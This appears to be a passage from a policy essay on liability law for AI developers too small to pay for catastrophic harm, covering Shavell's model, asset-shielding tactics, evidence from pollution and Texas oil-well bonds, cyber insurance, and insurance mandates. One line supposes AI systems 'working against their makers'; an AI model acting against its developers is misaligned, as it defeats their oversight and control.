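This condition is easier to meet, because most precautions remove only part of the risk. Shavell shows more generally that a company with very few assets takes no care under either rule. As its assets grow, it takes gradually more care under strict liability. Under negligence, it takes the same inadequate care as under strict liability until its assets reach a certain level, and full care above that level, which is lower than the harm.

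These results assume that the company knows the risks and cares only about money, that victims can always identify it, and that courts measure care accurately.

### A developer with $5 billion

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence using the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of this catastrophe is 2% without any safety regime. The developer can reduce it to 1% for $10 million, 0.5% for $50 million or 0.1% for $200 million. He argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive regimes, but he does not calculate the developer's costs. The table shows these costs under Shavell's assumptions.

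| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Safety cost plus expected harm | Safety cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the $200 million regime. Under strict liability, with only $5 billion to lose, it would choose the $10 million regime. Moving to the $50 million regime would cut the expected harm by $1 billion, but it would cost the developer another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected liability.

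Under negligence, if a court would require only the $50 million regime, the developer complies, as Ramakrishnan expects, because it then spends $50 million and owes nothing, while its best careless choice would cost it $60 million. But if the court would require the $200 million regime, the developer does better to spend $10 million and accept a 1% chance of losing everything.

A court that weighed costs against benefits accurately would require the $200 million regime, because the last $150 million of spending reduces expected harm by $800 million. But the developer would not comply with that standard, so the public would face a 1% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.5% under a laxer standard that the developer would meet. A jury is unlikely to choose the laxer standard after $200 billion of damage.

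Ramakrishnan recognises that the incentive depends on how well the developer expects courts to reward each reduction in risk. Suppose a jury would certainly condemn the $10 million regime but might excuse the $50 million one. The developer would then choose the $50 million regime only if it had a better than 60% chance of persuading the jury. In a similar example, he suggests that even a modest increase in the odds of escaping liability would be a significant incentive, but with these figures it would not be enough. The developer would not choose the $200 million regime at any odds, because it expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no precautions.

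The same arithmetic gives the assets a developer would need before each regime became its cheapest choice.

| Safety regime | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed if negligence law requires this regime |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | over $1 billion | over $500 million |
| $50 million | over $8 billion | over $4 billion |
| $200 million | over $37.5 billion | over $30 billion |

A developer needs a great deal of money, though less than $200 billion, to have a reason to take full care. A company with $20 billion whose model falls just below the compute threshold would choose the $50 million regime under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required the $200 million one.

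Shavell's analysis favours negligence in one respect, because it treats care as effort that leaves the company's assets intact, though he notes that money spent on care would reduce what victims could take. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost that money anyway, so care comes at a discount equal to the chance of the accident. The discount is tiny for an unlikely catastrophe. At a 1% risk, the $10 million regime effectively costs $9.9 million, and the developer with $5 billion would make the same choices as before.

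### The company with $20 million

If the company with $20 million also had a model with a 2% risk of catastrophe, it would expect to lose $400,000 by taking no precautions. It would buy none of the three regimes under either rule, because the cheapest costs 25 times its expected loss and it could not afford the other two.

Those prices are realistic for a frontier developer, but a small firm may have cheaper options. Suppose it could pay outside experts $300,000 to test the model before release, and that this would halve the risk to 1%. Under strict liability, the testing would save the company $200,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, the company would buy the testing if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, because it would then save $400,000 on average.

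The choice of rule matters here only for precautions that cost between $200,000 and $400,000. If the testing cost $500,000, the company would have no reason to buy it under either rule, even though halving the risk is worth $2 billion to the public. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is therefore much weaker for a small firm than for the large developers he has in mind.

The company also has too little reason to hold the model back. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million in assets. Similarly, if the company with $20 million expects to earn $1 million by publishing its model, it will publish because it expects to lose only $400,000, even though the expected harm to others is $4 billion.

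A jury could decide that the release itself was careless, as Ramakrishnan argues, but that wouldn't change the company's decision, because the company would still lose at most $20 million.

### Precautions that limit the size of a disaster

Shavell's model covers precautions that make an accident less likely, but other precautions reduce the harm an accident causes. For example, a developer that runs its own AI model can watch for an attack and cut the attacker off, and a developer testing an agent can limit how many copies run at once.

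*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that a company facing a ruinous accident has no financial reason to reduce the damage unless it can reduce it to an amount it can pay. If the company with $20 million could cut the damage from $200 billion to $1 billion, even a cheap precaution would save it nothing under strict liability, because it would lose its $20 million either way.

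Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that an attacker will use the company's service to cause $500 million of damage, and that a monitoring system costing $150,000 would limit the damage to $10 million. The system would reduce the expected damage to the public by $4.9 million. But a strictly liable company that can pay at most $20 million expects to lose only $200,000 without the system, compared with $250,000 with it ($150,000 for the system and $100,000 in expected damages), so it doesn't buy the system. If negligence law required monitoring, the company would buy it, because the system costs less than the $200,000 the company would expect to lose without it.

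Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that negligence works better than strict liability for both kinds of precaution, though a company with too few assets will still ignore the standard of care.

They also find that punitive damages can make things worse where the company controls the size of the harm. If the court doubled the damages for the $10 million accident, the company would lose its $20 million whether or not it had monitored the attacker. This is a problem for Weil's proposal to award large punitive damages after a near miss, because such awards make a small accident as ruinous as a large one.

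Punitive damages can help when a precaution affects only the chance of an accident. But the most a court can do is take everything the company has after every accident, and even that gives the company enough reason to take care only if its assets at least equal the average harm per accident.

Suppose 999 accidents in 1,000 do $1 million of harm each and the remaining one does $200 billion. The average is about $201 million. Even if the company with $20 million lost everything after every accident, it would pay less than a tenth of the average harm. A company with $20 billion could pay the full average, but only if courts added about $180 million in punitive damages to each $1 million accident, far above the single-digit multiples that the Supreme Court usually allows.

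### How assets get out of reach

In these calculations, A is what victims can collect, which may be much less than the company appears to be worth. Limited liability protects the owners' other property, though courts occasionally set it aside and hold the owners liable ("piercing the corporate veil"). Victims can also sue a founder who was personally careless, but few founders could pay much of a large judgment. As Shavell notes, American states typically set no minimum capital for new companies, so a developer can start with very little.

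A rich company can also limit its liability by training and publishing a model through a subsidiary. If a company with $20 billion published a model with a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, it would expect to lose $400 million, while a subsidiary with $20 million would expect to lose $400,000. To recover money from the parent, victims would have to persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two companies or prove that the parent itself was careless.

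Companies also pay money out to their owners. Courts can reverse payments made to keep money from creditors, usually within a few years, but they generally don't reverse an ordinary dividend that a healthy company paid long before anyone was hurt. This matters for published weights because someone can misuse them years after the developer has distributed its profits.

Borrowing can have a similar effect. In bankruptcy, a lender with a claim on particular assets is paid first from their value, and accident victims share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. If the company with $20 million borrows $15 million against its assets and pays the cash to its shareholders, the victims can reach only $5 million. The company still has to repay the loan, but its shareholders already have the cash. Its expected loss from a 2% risk falls from $400,000 to $100,000.

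Many AI start-ups have little they could sell to pay damages. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that most of their assets are either staff, who can leave, or algorithms, reputation and know-how, which are hard to sell after a bankruptcy. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A developer that has published its best model's weights has even less to sell, since anyone can download the model.

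Victims may also be unable to collect from assets abroad. A court can order the seizure of property in its own country, but victims must ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment against property elsewhere, and that court may refuse. A developer with $20 million in its home country and a $100,000 bank balance in the victims' country may reasonably treat $100,000 as the most it would have to pay.

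A company may also avoid paying because nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes this from inability to pay, since earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters because larger awards can make up for untraced attacks, but only if the developer can pay them. The company with $20 million that publishes its weights may be both hard to trace and unable to pay in full. If victims could identify it after only one attack in ten, its expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $40,000.

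### Large companies that a catastrophe would ruin

Even a large company can be judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan notes that some AI disasters would bankrupt even the richest developers. In one of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, it will choose the more profitable way because it would lose everything in either disaster.

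Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which AI companies a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to raise the money from investors, but both are much larger now.

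He had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it was not, at least for the leading companies. However, he chose $20 billion because it was roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. That figure is a tenth of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example.

The limit matters more often for small companies than for large ones. A company with $20 billion has to pay in full for every accident up to that amount, so it has good reason to prevent nearly all of them. The company with $20 million can reach the limit with one accident that badly injures a few dozen people.

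Software makes such accidents easy to cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes small companies that use AI to give legal advice to thousands of people at little cost. If the same error cost each of 10,000 customers $5,000, the losses would total $50 million, more than twice what the company with $20 million owns.

### Other reasons to be careful

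Shavell's model counts only the loss of the company's current assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout describes, point out that owners also lose the company's future profits in bankruptcy. Suppose investors value the company with $20 million at $600 million because they expect it to grow. A 2% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $12 million, so the company would pay for the $10 million regime if a jury would accept it as reasonable care. Under strict liability it still would not pay, because halving the risk would save the owners only $6 million. Victims would be no better off after an accident, since they could not collect the profits the company had hoped to make.

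This motive weakens if the company is likely to fail anyway. If the owners think there is an even chance that it will run out of money before any lawsuit ends, their expected loss drops from $12 million to $6 million, which is less than the $10 million regime would cost. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm whose main danger is low profits takes even less care than one would expect from its lack of assets alone. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in that position, because falling behind competitors threatens them more immediately than a rare catastrophe does.

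Investors have the same protection as the owners, so a fund that has put $5 million into the company can lose at most $5 million, whether the model causes $50 million of damage or $200 billion. Venture investors also expect many of their companies to fail, so a 2% chance of one more failure is unlikely to worry them much. They may still insist on safety testing to protect their reputation, or because customers want it.

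Reputation is a strong motive for established companies. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found the reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. A small publisher of free model weights with no well-known brand has less reputation to protect. Its founders could also start again under another name, though a link to a catastrophe would be hard to leave behind.

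Criminal law can punish people who have no money. Shavell suggests that the fear of prison may persuade someone to take care when the fear of losing their assets would not, but he notes that criminal punishment is costly for society. Prosecutors would also usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt something worse than ordinary carelessness, so a founder who skipped a test that few small companies run would probably face little risk of conviction.

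Many founders also don't want to hurt anyone, and some started their companies because they worry about AI safety. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash, because such people care about more than the balance sheet, including winning the race to build advanced AI. A founder who believes that the first company to build it will shape the future may take risks that no sum of damages would discourage.

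A small company's most dependable motive to take care is probably the fear of accidents it could pay for. Suppose the company with $20 million also has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million accident, such as a data leak, and that $200,000 of security work would halve both that risk and the 2% risk of catastrophe. Halving the risk of the smaller accident alone saves the company an expected $250,000, so the company has reason to do the work, which also protects the public against catastrophe.

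That depends on the two accidents having the same cause. Better security may prevent both a data leak and the theft of a dangerous model, but it does nothing to stop a stranger from misusing weights the company has published. Testing a model for its ability to attack power grids may not prevent any small accidents. In that case, the company would have no financial reason to spend $500,000 on it.

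## What hazardous industries show about small firms and lawsuits

Economists have tested Shavell's prediction on toxic waste, chemical plants and oil wells, where accidents happen often enough to study and many companies are too small to pay for the damage they do. Nobody can test it on AI catastrophes, because there is no record of past ones.

### Accidental spills and strict liability

Superfund, a 1980 federal law, makes companies pay to clean up the toxic sites they leave behind. Many states have smaller versions, with liability rules that differ and have changed over time. *Accidents waiting to happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) used those differences to study accidental releases of pollution. It found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but that the effect varied with firm size.

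A state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, so a simple comparison could link strict liability with more pollution. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated the adoption of strict liability and the number of releases together. In their 2001 draft, strict liability appears to reduce releases only when they do this, so the finding depends on how well they modelled the states' reasons for changing the law. A 1999 draft used state totals for 1987 to 1995, which do not show which company caused which spill.

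The 2001 draft suggests that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, "may have specialized in risk". If so, strict liability pushes some dangerous work towards the companies least able to pay for accidents. In AI, a large laboratory that fears a court judgment might decline to publish a model that is good at hacking, and a small company might fine-tune an older model to meet the demand. This shift could do more harm with AI than with waste, because a small developer that publishes a dangerous model adds to the number in circulation, whereas a small waste firm takes over chemicals that another company already had.

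Superfund also pays for cleanups when the polluter is bankrupt or can't be identified, for example after someone dumps waste at night. No similar fund exists for people harmed by an AI model whose developer is bankrupt or can't be identified.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up a toxic site left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while others made it pay only if a court pierced the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so a parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting site.

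Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, treated the ruling as a natural experiment. Parents of plants in the regions with broad tests gained protection, while little changed for the others. They used the toxic releases that plants reported to the federal government from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, between the two sets of regions.

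In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was strongest in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts.

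Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, so the estimate depends heavily on the rest. Plants report their own releases, but a government audit found that their figures were within 3% of surveyors' estimates in most industries, which makes misreporting an unlikely explanation. Some of the effect could come from weaker enforcement, because regulators had less reason to pursue a nearly insolvent subsidiary once they could no longer collect from its parent.

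The finding partly supports the case for liability. Companies changed their equipment because of cleanup bills that might arrive years later, which counts against Ball's view that managers tend to ignore extreme losses. But a cleanup bill is much more predictable than a catastrophe. Waste accumulates every year at a known site, so a manager can budget for the cleanup. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger will misuse a model is much harder to plan for.

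In AI, the study applies most directly to a rich company that publishes a model through a subsidiary. That company might react more strongly than the chemical firms did, because American frontier AI laws don't bind uncovered developers. A separate federal law regulated waste at the chemical firms' working plants throughout the study period.

A later study of chemical companies reports a much larger figure. Adding one layer to a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *new study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The extra layers may not be the cause, because companies with dirtier businesses may have other reasons to add them.

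A company can also move a hazard outside its corporate group. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of large liabilities leads companies to divest dangerous stages of production, which would help explain the growth of small firms in hazardous trades. Lower costs, among other things, could also explain that growth, so it is weaker evidence than a change in the law that affected only some plants. In AI, a large developer could similarly pay a small contractor to build the hacking version of its model. The ARCH Act would still make a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe that version caused.

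### Texas drillers before and after compulsory bonds

An oil company is supposed to plug its wells with cement when they stop producing, to keep oil, gas and salt water out of groundwater. If the company goes out of business first, the state inherits an "orphan" well. Texas law had long made drillers responsible for their wells, but many small drillers could escape that responsibility through bankruptcy. In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every driller to hold a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for environmental costs if the driller does not.

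Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened next. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule reached them, and Boomhower could compare companies that already had bonds with companies that did not yet need them. He calculated how many companies left the industry each year (counting from March):

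| Size of company by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Among the companies that left the market, the number of wells orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 22–24%. Small drillers accounted for that drop, while large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). It adds that insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, and that the drillers with the worst records left the market. Output from the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%, and larger companies with better records made up most of the lost production.

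The evidence on blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) is weaker. Their rate fell by 69% after the law passed, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. But half of the blowout records lacked the permit number that would identify the driller, so he used statewide totals and could not show that small companies were responsible for the fall. The Texas list of orphan wells also leaves out some that the state had already plugged. That would distort the comparison only if the state had favoured plugging wells orphaned just before the rule or those orphaned just after it.

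Of the studies of pollution and drilling, this one is the most relevant to the company with $20 million. Texas drillers were liable both before and after 2002, but afterward they could no longer avoid paying. Many of the smallest then left the industry or took more care. Liability without a guarantee of payment had evidently been too weak a deterrent.

The company with $20 million would not have been a small driller, though. Four-fifths of Texas producers had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and a fifth had less than $27,000. By Boomhower's rough estimate, one orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, more than four times the yearly revenue of any producer in the smallest group. A company with $20 million could pay for the damage from more than 160 such wells. But a $200 billion disaster would bankrupt even a company with $20 billion. The study therefore suggests that large AI companies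 could behave like small drillers if they took seriously the risk of a disaster big enough to bankrupt them.

AI lacks some features of the Texas case. The state had a list of every driller and could refuse to renew a licence. When a driller became insolvent, the state's claim for environmental costs ranked ahead of secured lenders, so a driller could not defeat that claim by borrowing against its assets. Victims of an AI accident would usually rank behind secured lenders.

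An orphan well is most like a published model whose developer has closed down, because both remain dangerous after the responsible company has gone. Texas can plug the well, at an average cost of about $14,000, but no one can recall a model's weights from every computer that holds a copy.

Some drillers avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells change hands often, especially low-earning ones, which tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce similar amounts afterwards but are less likely to be plugged. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI company could similarly sell an old model to a buyer with few assets, although it could still face a claim that it had been careless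 before the sale.

### Why lawsuits and insurance did little for cybersecurity

Drillers and chemical plants leave physical evidence at known sites. Cybersecurity is closer to AI because attackers hide, software changes quickly and victims often cannot tell what went wrong. Companies with poor security have long faced lawsuits after data breaches, and many have bought insurance against them. In principle, insurers would charge careless companies more, and those companies would improve their security to save money. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen.

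Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Most early policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to disclose those. Past claims were also a poor guide to future ones because attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled.

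Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. An insurer that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that did not. Most therefore set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

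Suppose an insurer charged every AI company 1% of its revenue. A developer with $2 million in revenue would pay $20,000 a year, whether or not it spent $300,000 on testing its model. Publishing a hacking model for free would not change its revenue, so its premium would stay the same.

In cybersecurity, insurers' claims records did not always show which precautions worked. The lawyers insurers hired to manage an incident sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. This resembles Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that avoid testing, but it had already happened, and it involved the insurers as well as the companies they covered.

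Insurers also limited the cover they sold, because an attack on a single widely used system, such as Windows or Amazon's cloud service, could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, because many businesses depend on a few models. They also think companies may discount risks that insurers refuse to cover. This would change little for a developer with $20 million, which already discounts losses above that amount.

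Their account explains why insurance gave companies weak incentives, but it does not measure how secure those companies would have been without liability or insurance. So it gives more reason to doubt insurers as safety inspectors than to conclude that lawsuits have no effect. Schwarcz and Wolff also think that if companies had been required to report attacks twenty years ago, insurers would know much more about which precautions work, so they prefer California's SB 53, which focuses on reporting, to laws that focus on liability. But insurers would still have little information about small AI companies that SB 53 does not cover.

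### The case that AI insurance will work better

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that the early record was poor but says insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of using yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on some required precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout's employer insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says he completed the research before joining.

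He thinks insurers can learn about AI more easily than they learned about nuclear power, because they can attack a model to see how it fails, and this is fairly cheap. This seems to be his best point about small developers, since an insurer could run the same tests on a ten-person company's model as on a large laboratory's, without relying on the company's paperwork. However, a test before the weights are published would not cover what strangers later add to them.

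Trout also defends crude premiums, arguing that a premium that rises with a company's size and the scale of its deployment makes risky expansion more expensive, even if the insurer ignores the company's precautions. This works for a company that charges for each use of its model, but it works badly for a publisher of free weights, which may not know how many people use its model and whose risk depends little on its own size.

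His historical examples are workplace injuries and nuclear power. After American states made employers clearly liable for workers' injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that there would be about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

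Factory injuries were frequent and visible, so an insurer could soon learn which employers were dangerous. The nuclear example is more relevant to catastrophes, since it shows that insurers can price a rare event with little data. But a nuclear insurer covers a few known plants that its engineers can inspect. An AI insurer would have to find small developers before it could inspect them, and it would have no control over the models they had already published.

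Trout expects that if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, the largest companies will insure themselves through subsidiaries, while smaller ones will go uninsured or pay very high premiums. He wants public policy to prevent this. Neither side expects the ordinary insurance market to make small developers careful about catastrophes without such a policy.

They disagree more about how similar AI is to cybersecurity. Trout expects fewer intelligent adversaries in AI, as long as AI systems are not working against their makers. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for published weights, where the main danger is a criminal who adapts the model and hides the evidence, as a hacker does.

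### What would count as direct evidence about AI developers

Schwarcz and Wolff base their argument on cybersecurity, and Trout's is based on factories and reactors. None of them cites a small AI developer that tested a model more thoroughly, or decided against releasing one, because it feared a lawsuit. A single example would be hard to interpret, because a start-up that makes its product safer after a family sues may be responding to the suit, to regulators, to bad press or to its own conscience.

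Counting disasters would not show whether fear of lawsuits makes small developers safer either. Suppose 1,000 small developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and fear of lawsuits halves it. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 without that fear and 0.5 with it, and no statistical test could reliably tell the two apart. Akey and Appel avoided a similar problem by measuring precautions as well as pollution, which they could do only because federal law required plants to report both.

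A study of AI would also need some developers to face more liability than others. For toxic waste, liability differed between states, and a plant's location usually determined which court's rule applied. Researchers couldn't compare publishers of AI models this way if they all have to satisfy the strictest state's law, wherever they are based.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could offer a better contrast, because it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and exempts non-commercial open-source software. Researchers could run the same safety tests on models that small companies and hobbyists published before and after that date. If the companies' models became harder to misuse, or companies began to hold back the most dangerous ones, while hobbyists made no similar changes, liability would be a likely reason. Researchers should not rely on developers' published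 safety reports, because a company that fears a lawsuit might test more and disclose less.

Such a study would have its own weaknesses, because some companies might present their releases as non-commercial to qualify for the exemption, and the directive does not cover most of the losses in a catastrophe. Confidential interviews could fill some of the gaps. A researcher could ask small developers about their latest release, whether a lawyer or insurer had advised on it, and what they changed as a result, then check the answers against dated emails. To test Shavell's prediction, the interviews would have to include companies that could pay for a serious accident and companies that could not.

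## Insurance, shared liability and claims against others who can pay

Texas drillers took more care or left the industry once the state made them show in advance that someone would pay for any damage they caused. Several proposals would take a similar approach to AI by making developers buy insurance, join a pool or pay a fee before anything goes wrong. Others would let victims collect from a richer company or person connected with the developer.

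### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Suppose the company with $20 million is strictly liable and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. Testing for $500,000 a year would halve that risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss would charge about $2 million a year, before its own costs. The company wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily, because without it the company expects to lose only $200,000 a year. As Shavell pointed out, most of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

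A legislature could make the policy compulsory, or it could require the company to hold $200 million in assets.

| Rule | What the company gains each year by halving the risk | Does it pay $500,000 for testing? |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $100,000 | No |
| Full insurance, premium follows the risk | $1 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Minimum assets of $200 million | $1 million | Yes |

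Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, an insured company has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which would at least take precautions that cost less than $100,000. Shavell reached the same conclusion in general terms.

A minimum-asset rule doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement, but it treats safe and dangerous firms alike. A ten-person company with a harmless model would have to hold $200 million in assets, while an insurer that understood the model would charge the company very little. Such a rule would shut out many small firms whose work is worth its risks.

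Besides adjusting premiums, an insurer can inspect the policyholder, require particular safeguards, make the policyholder bear part of each loss, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. Refusing to pay fits badly with compulsory insurance because it leaves victims with nothing. A legislature could require the insurer to pay them anyway and let it recover the money from the developer, but here the insurer would recover at most $20 million.

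In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) compare mandatory insurance for AI developers to compulsory car insurance. They expect insurers to tie premiums to safety standards and certification.

### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers offer very little cover compared with the possible losses. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the same outlet that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He and other specialist insurers have an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

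OpenAI has obtained some cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Accounts of the amount differ, and Semafor gives $300 million as the upper figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit. The company's filing for its stock-market listing warns that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

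Small firms more often rely on ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are now rewriting these. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets them exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI when they write general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

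Bloomberg Law describes some specialist AI policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain. A company that publishes weights can't control what strangers use them for. Many technology policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A company that stopped paying premiums in 2027 would probably have no cover if an attacker used its model in 2029. An insurance mandate for publishers would need something closer to the drillers' bond, paid for at release and lasting as long as the weights remain dangerous.

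Price would also be a problem. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a frontier developer could perhaps buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6–10% of the limit each year. At those rates, the company with $20 million would spend $12–20 million a year on $200 million of cover. The policy would pay only 2% of the $10 billion of physical harm in the power grid example.

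### A mandate for a few companies or for many

Trout expects little from a law that requires a wide range of AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover. Insurers would compete for customers, set prices with little investigation and learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest AI companies would satisfy the law through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent, and so would face no outside scrutiny.

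He prefers a mandate that covers only a few developers at the frontier, requires at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bars captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. He thinks commercial insurers would refuse to offer that much, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. An insurer that stood to lose billions on a handful of developers would have good reason to hire engineers and inspect those developers.

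That is a convincing argument for leaving small companies out, but insurance would make the biggest difference to what those companies could pay. A $2 billion policy adds little to what a company with hundreds of billions in assets could already pay, but it would mean a hundredfold increase for the company with $20 million. Trout suggests that if a mandate applied to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. This would work for a company that charges for each use of its model, but a publisher of free weights may not know how much its model is used.

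Regulators could require a joint underwriting association to accept small developers at prices they can afford, as some American states do for drivers whom ordinary insurers reject. But a subsidised premium would no longer show the developer how dangerous its model is. Trout notes that federal law would stop a mutual insurer from arbitrarily excluding AI companies, so a small developer might be able to join one, but without a mandate it would have no reason to pay.

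### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with similar problems in nuclear power, which private insurers had refused to cover. Each American site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country owes a share of the excess, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. The operator's coverage pays even if a supplier was at fault, so suppliers rarely need their own. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove negligence.

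American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private layer of nuclear liability insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what its inspectors find. Trout would give AI developers similar liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. It would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue nobody else. If only one company can owe damages for an accident, insurers don't have to set money aside several times for the same loss. He prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts judge care largely by industry practice, so under negligence a monopoly insurer could hold down claims by keeping the industry's standards low.

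The cap weakens deterrence. Trout thinks a high enough cap would weaken it only a little, since developers' safety efforts probably stop rising beyond a certain level of damages. But in the earlier example of a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, a strictly liable developer would choose the safest regime only if it had more than $37.5 billion at stake. With a $16 billion cap, even the richest company would choose a regime that left the risk five times higher.

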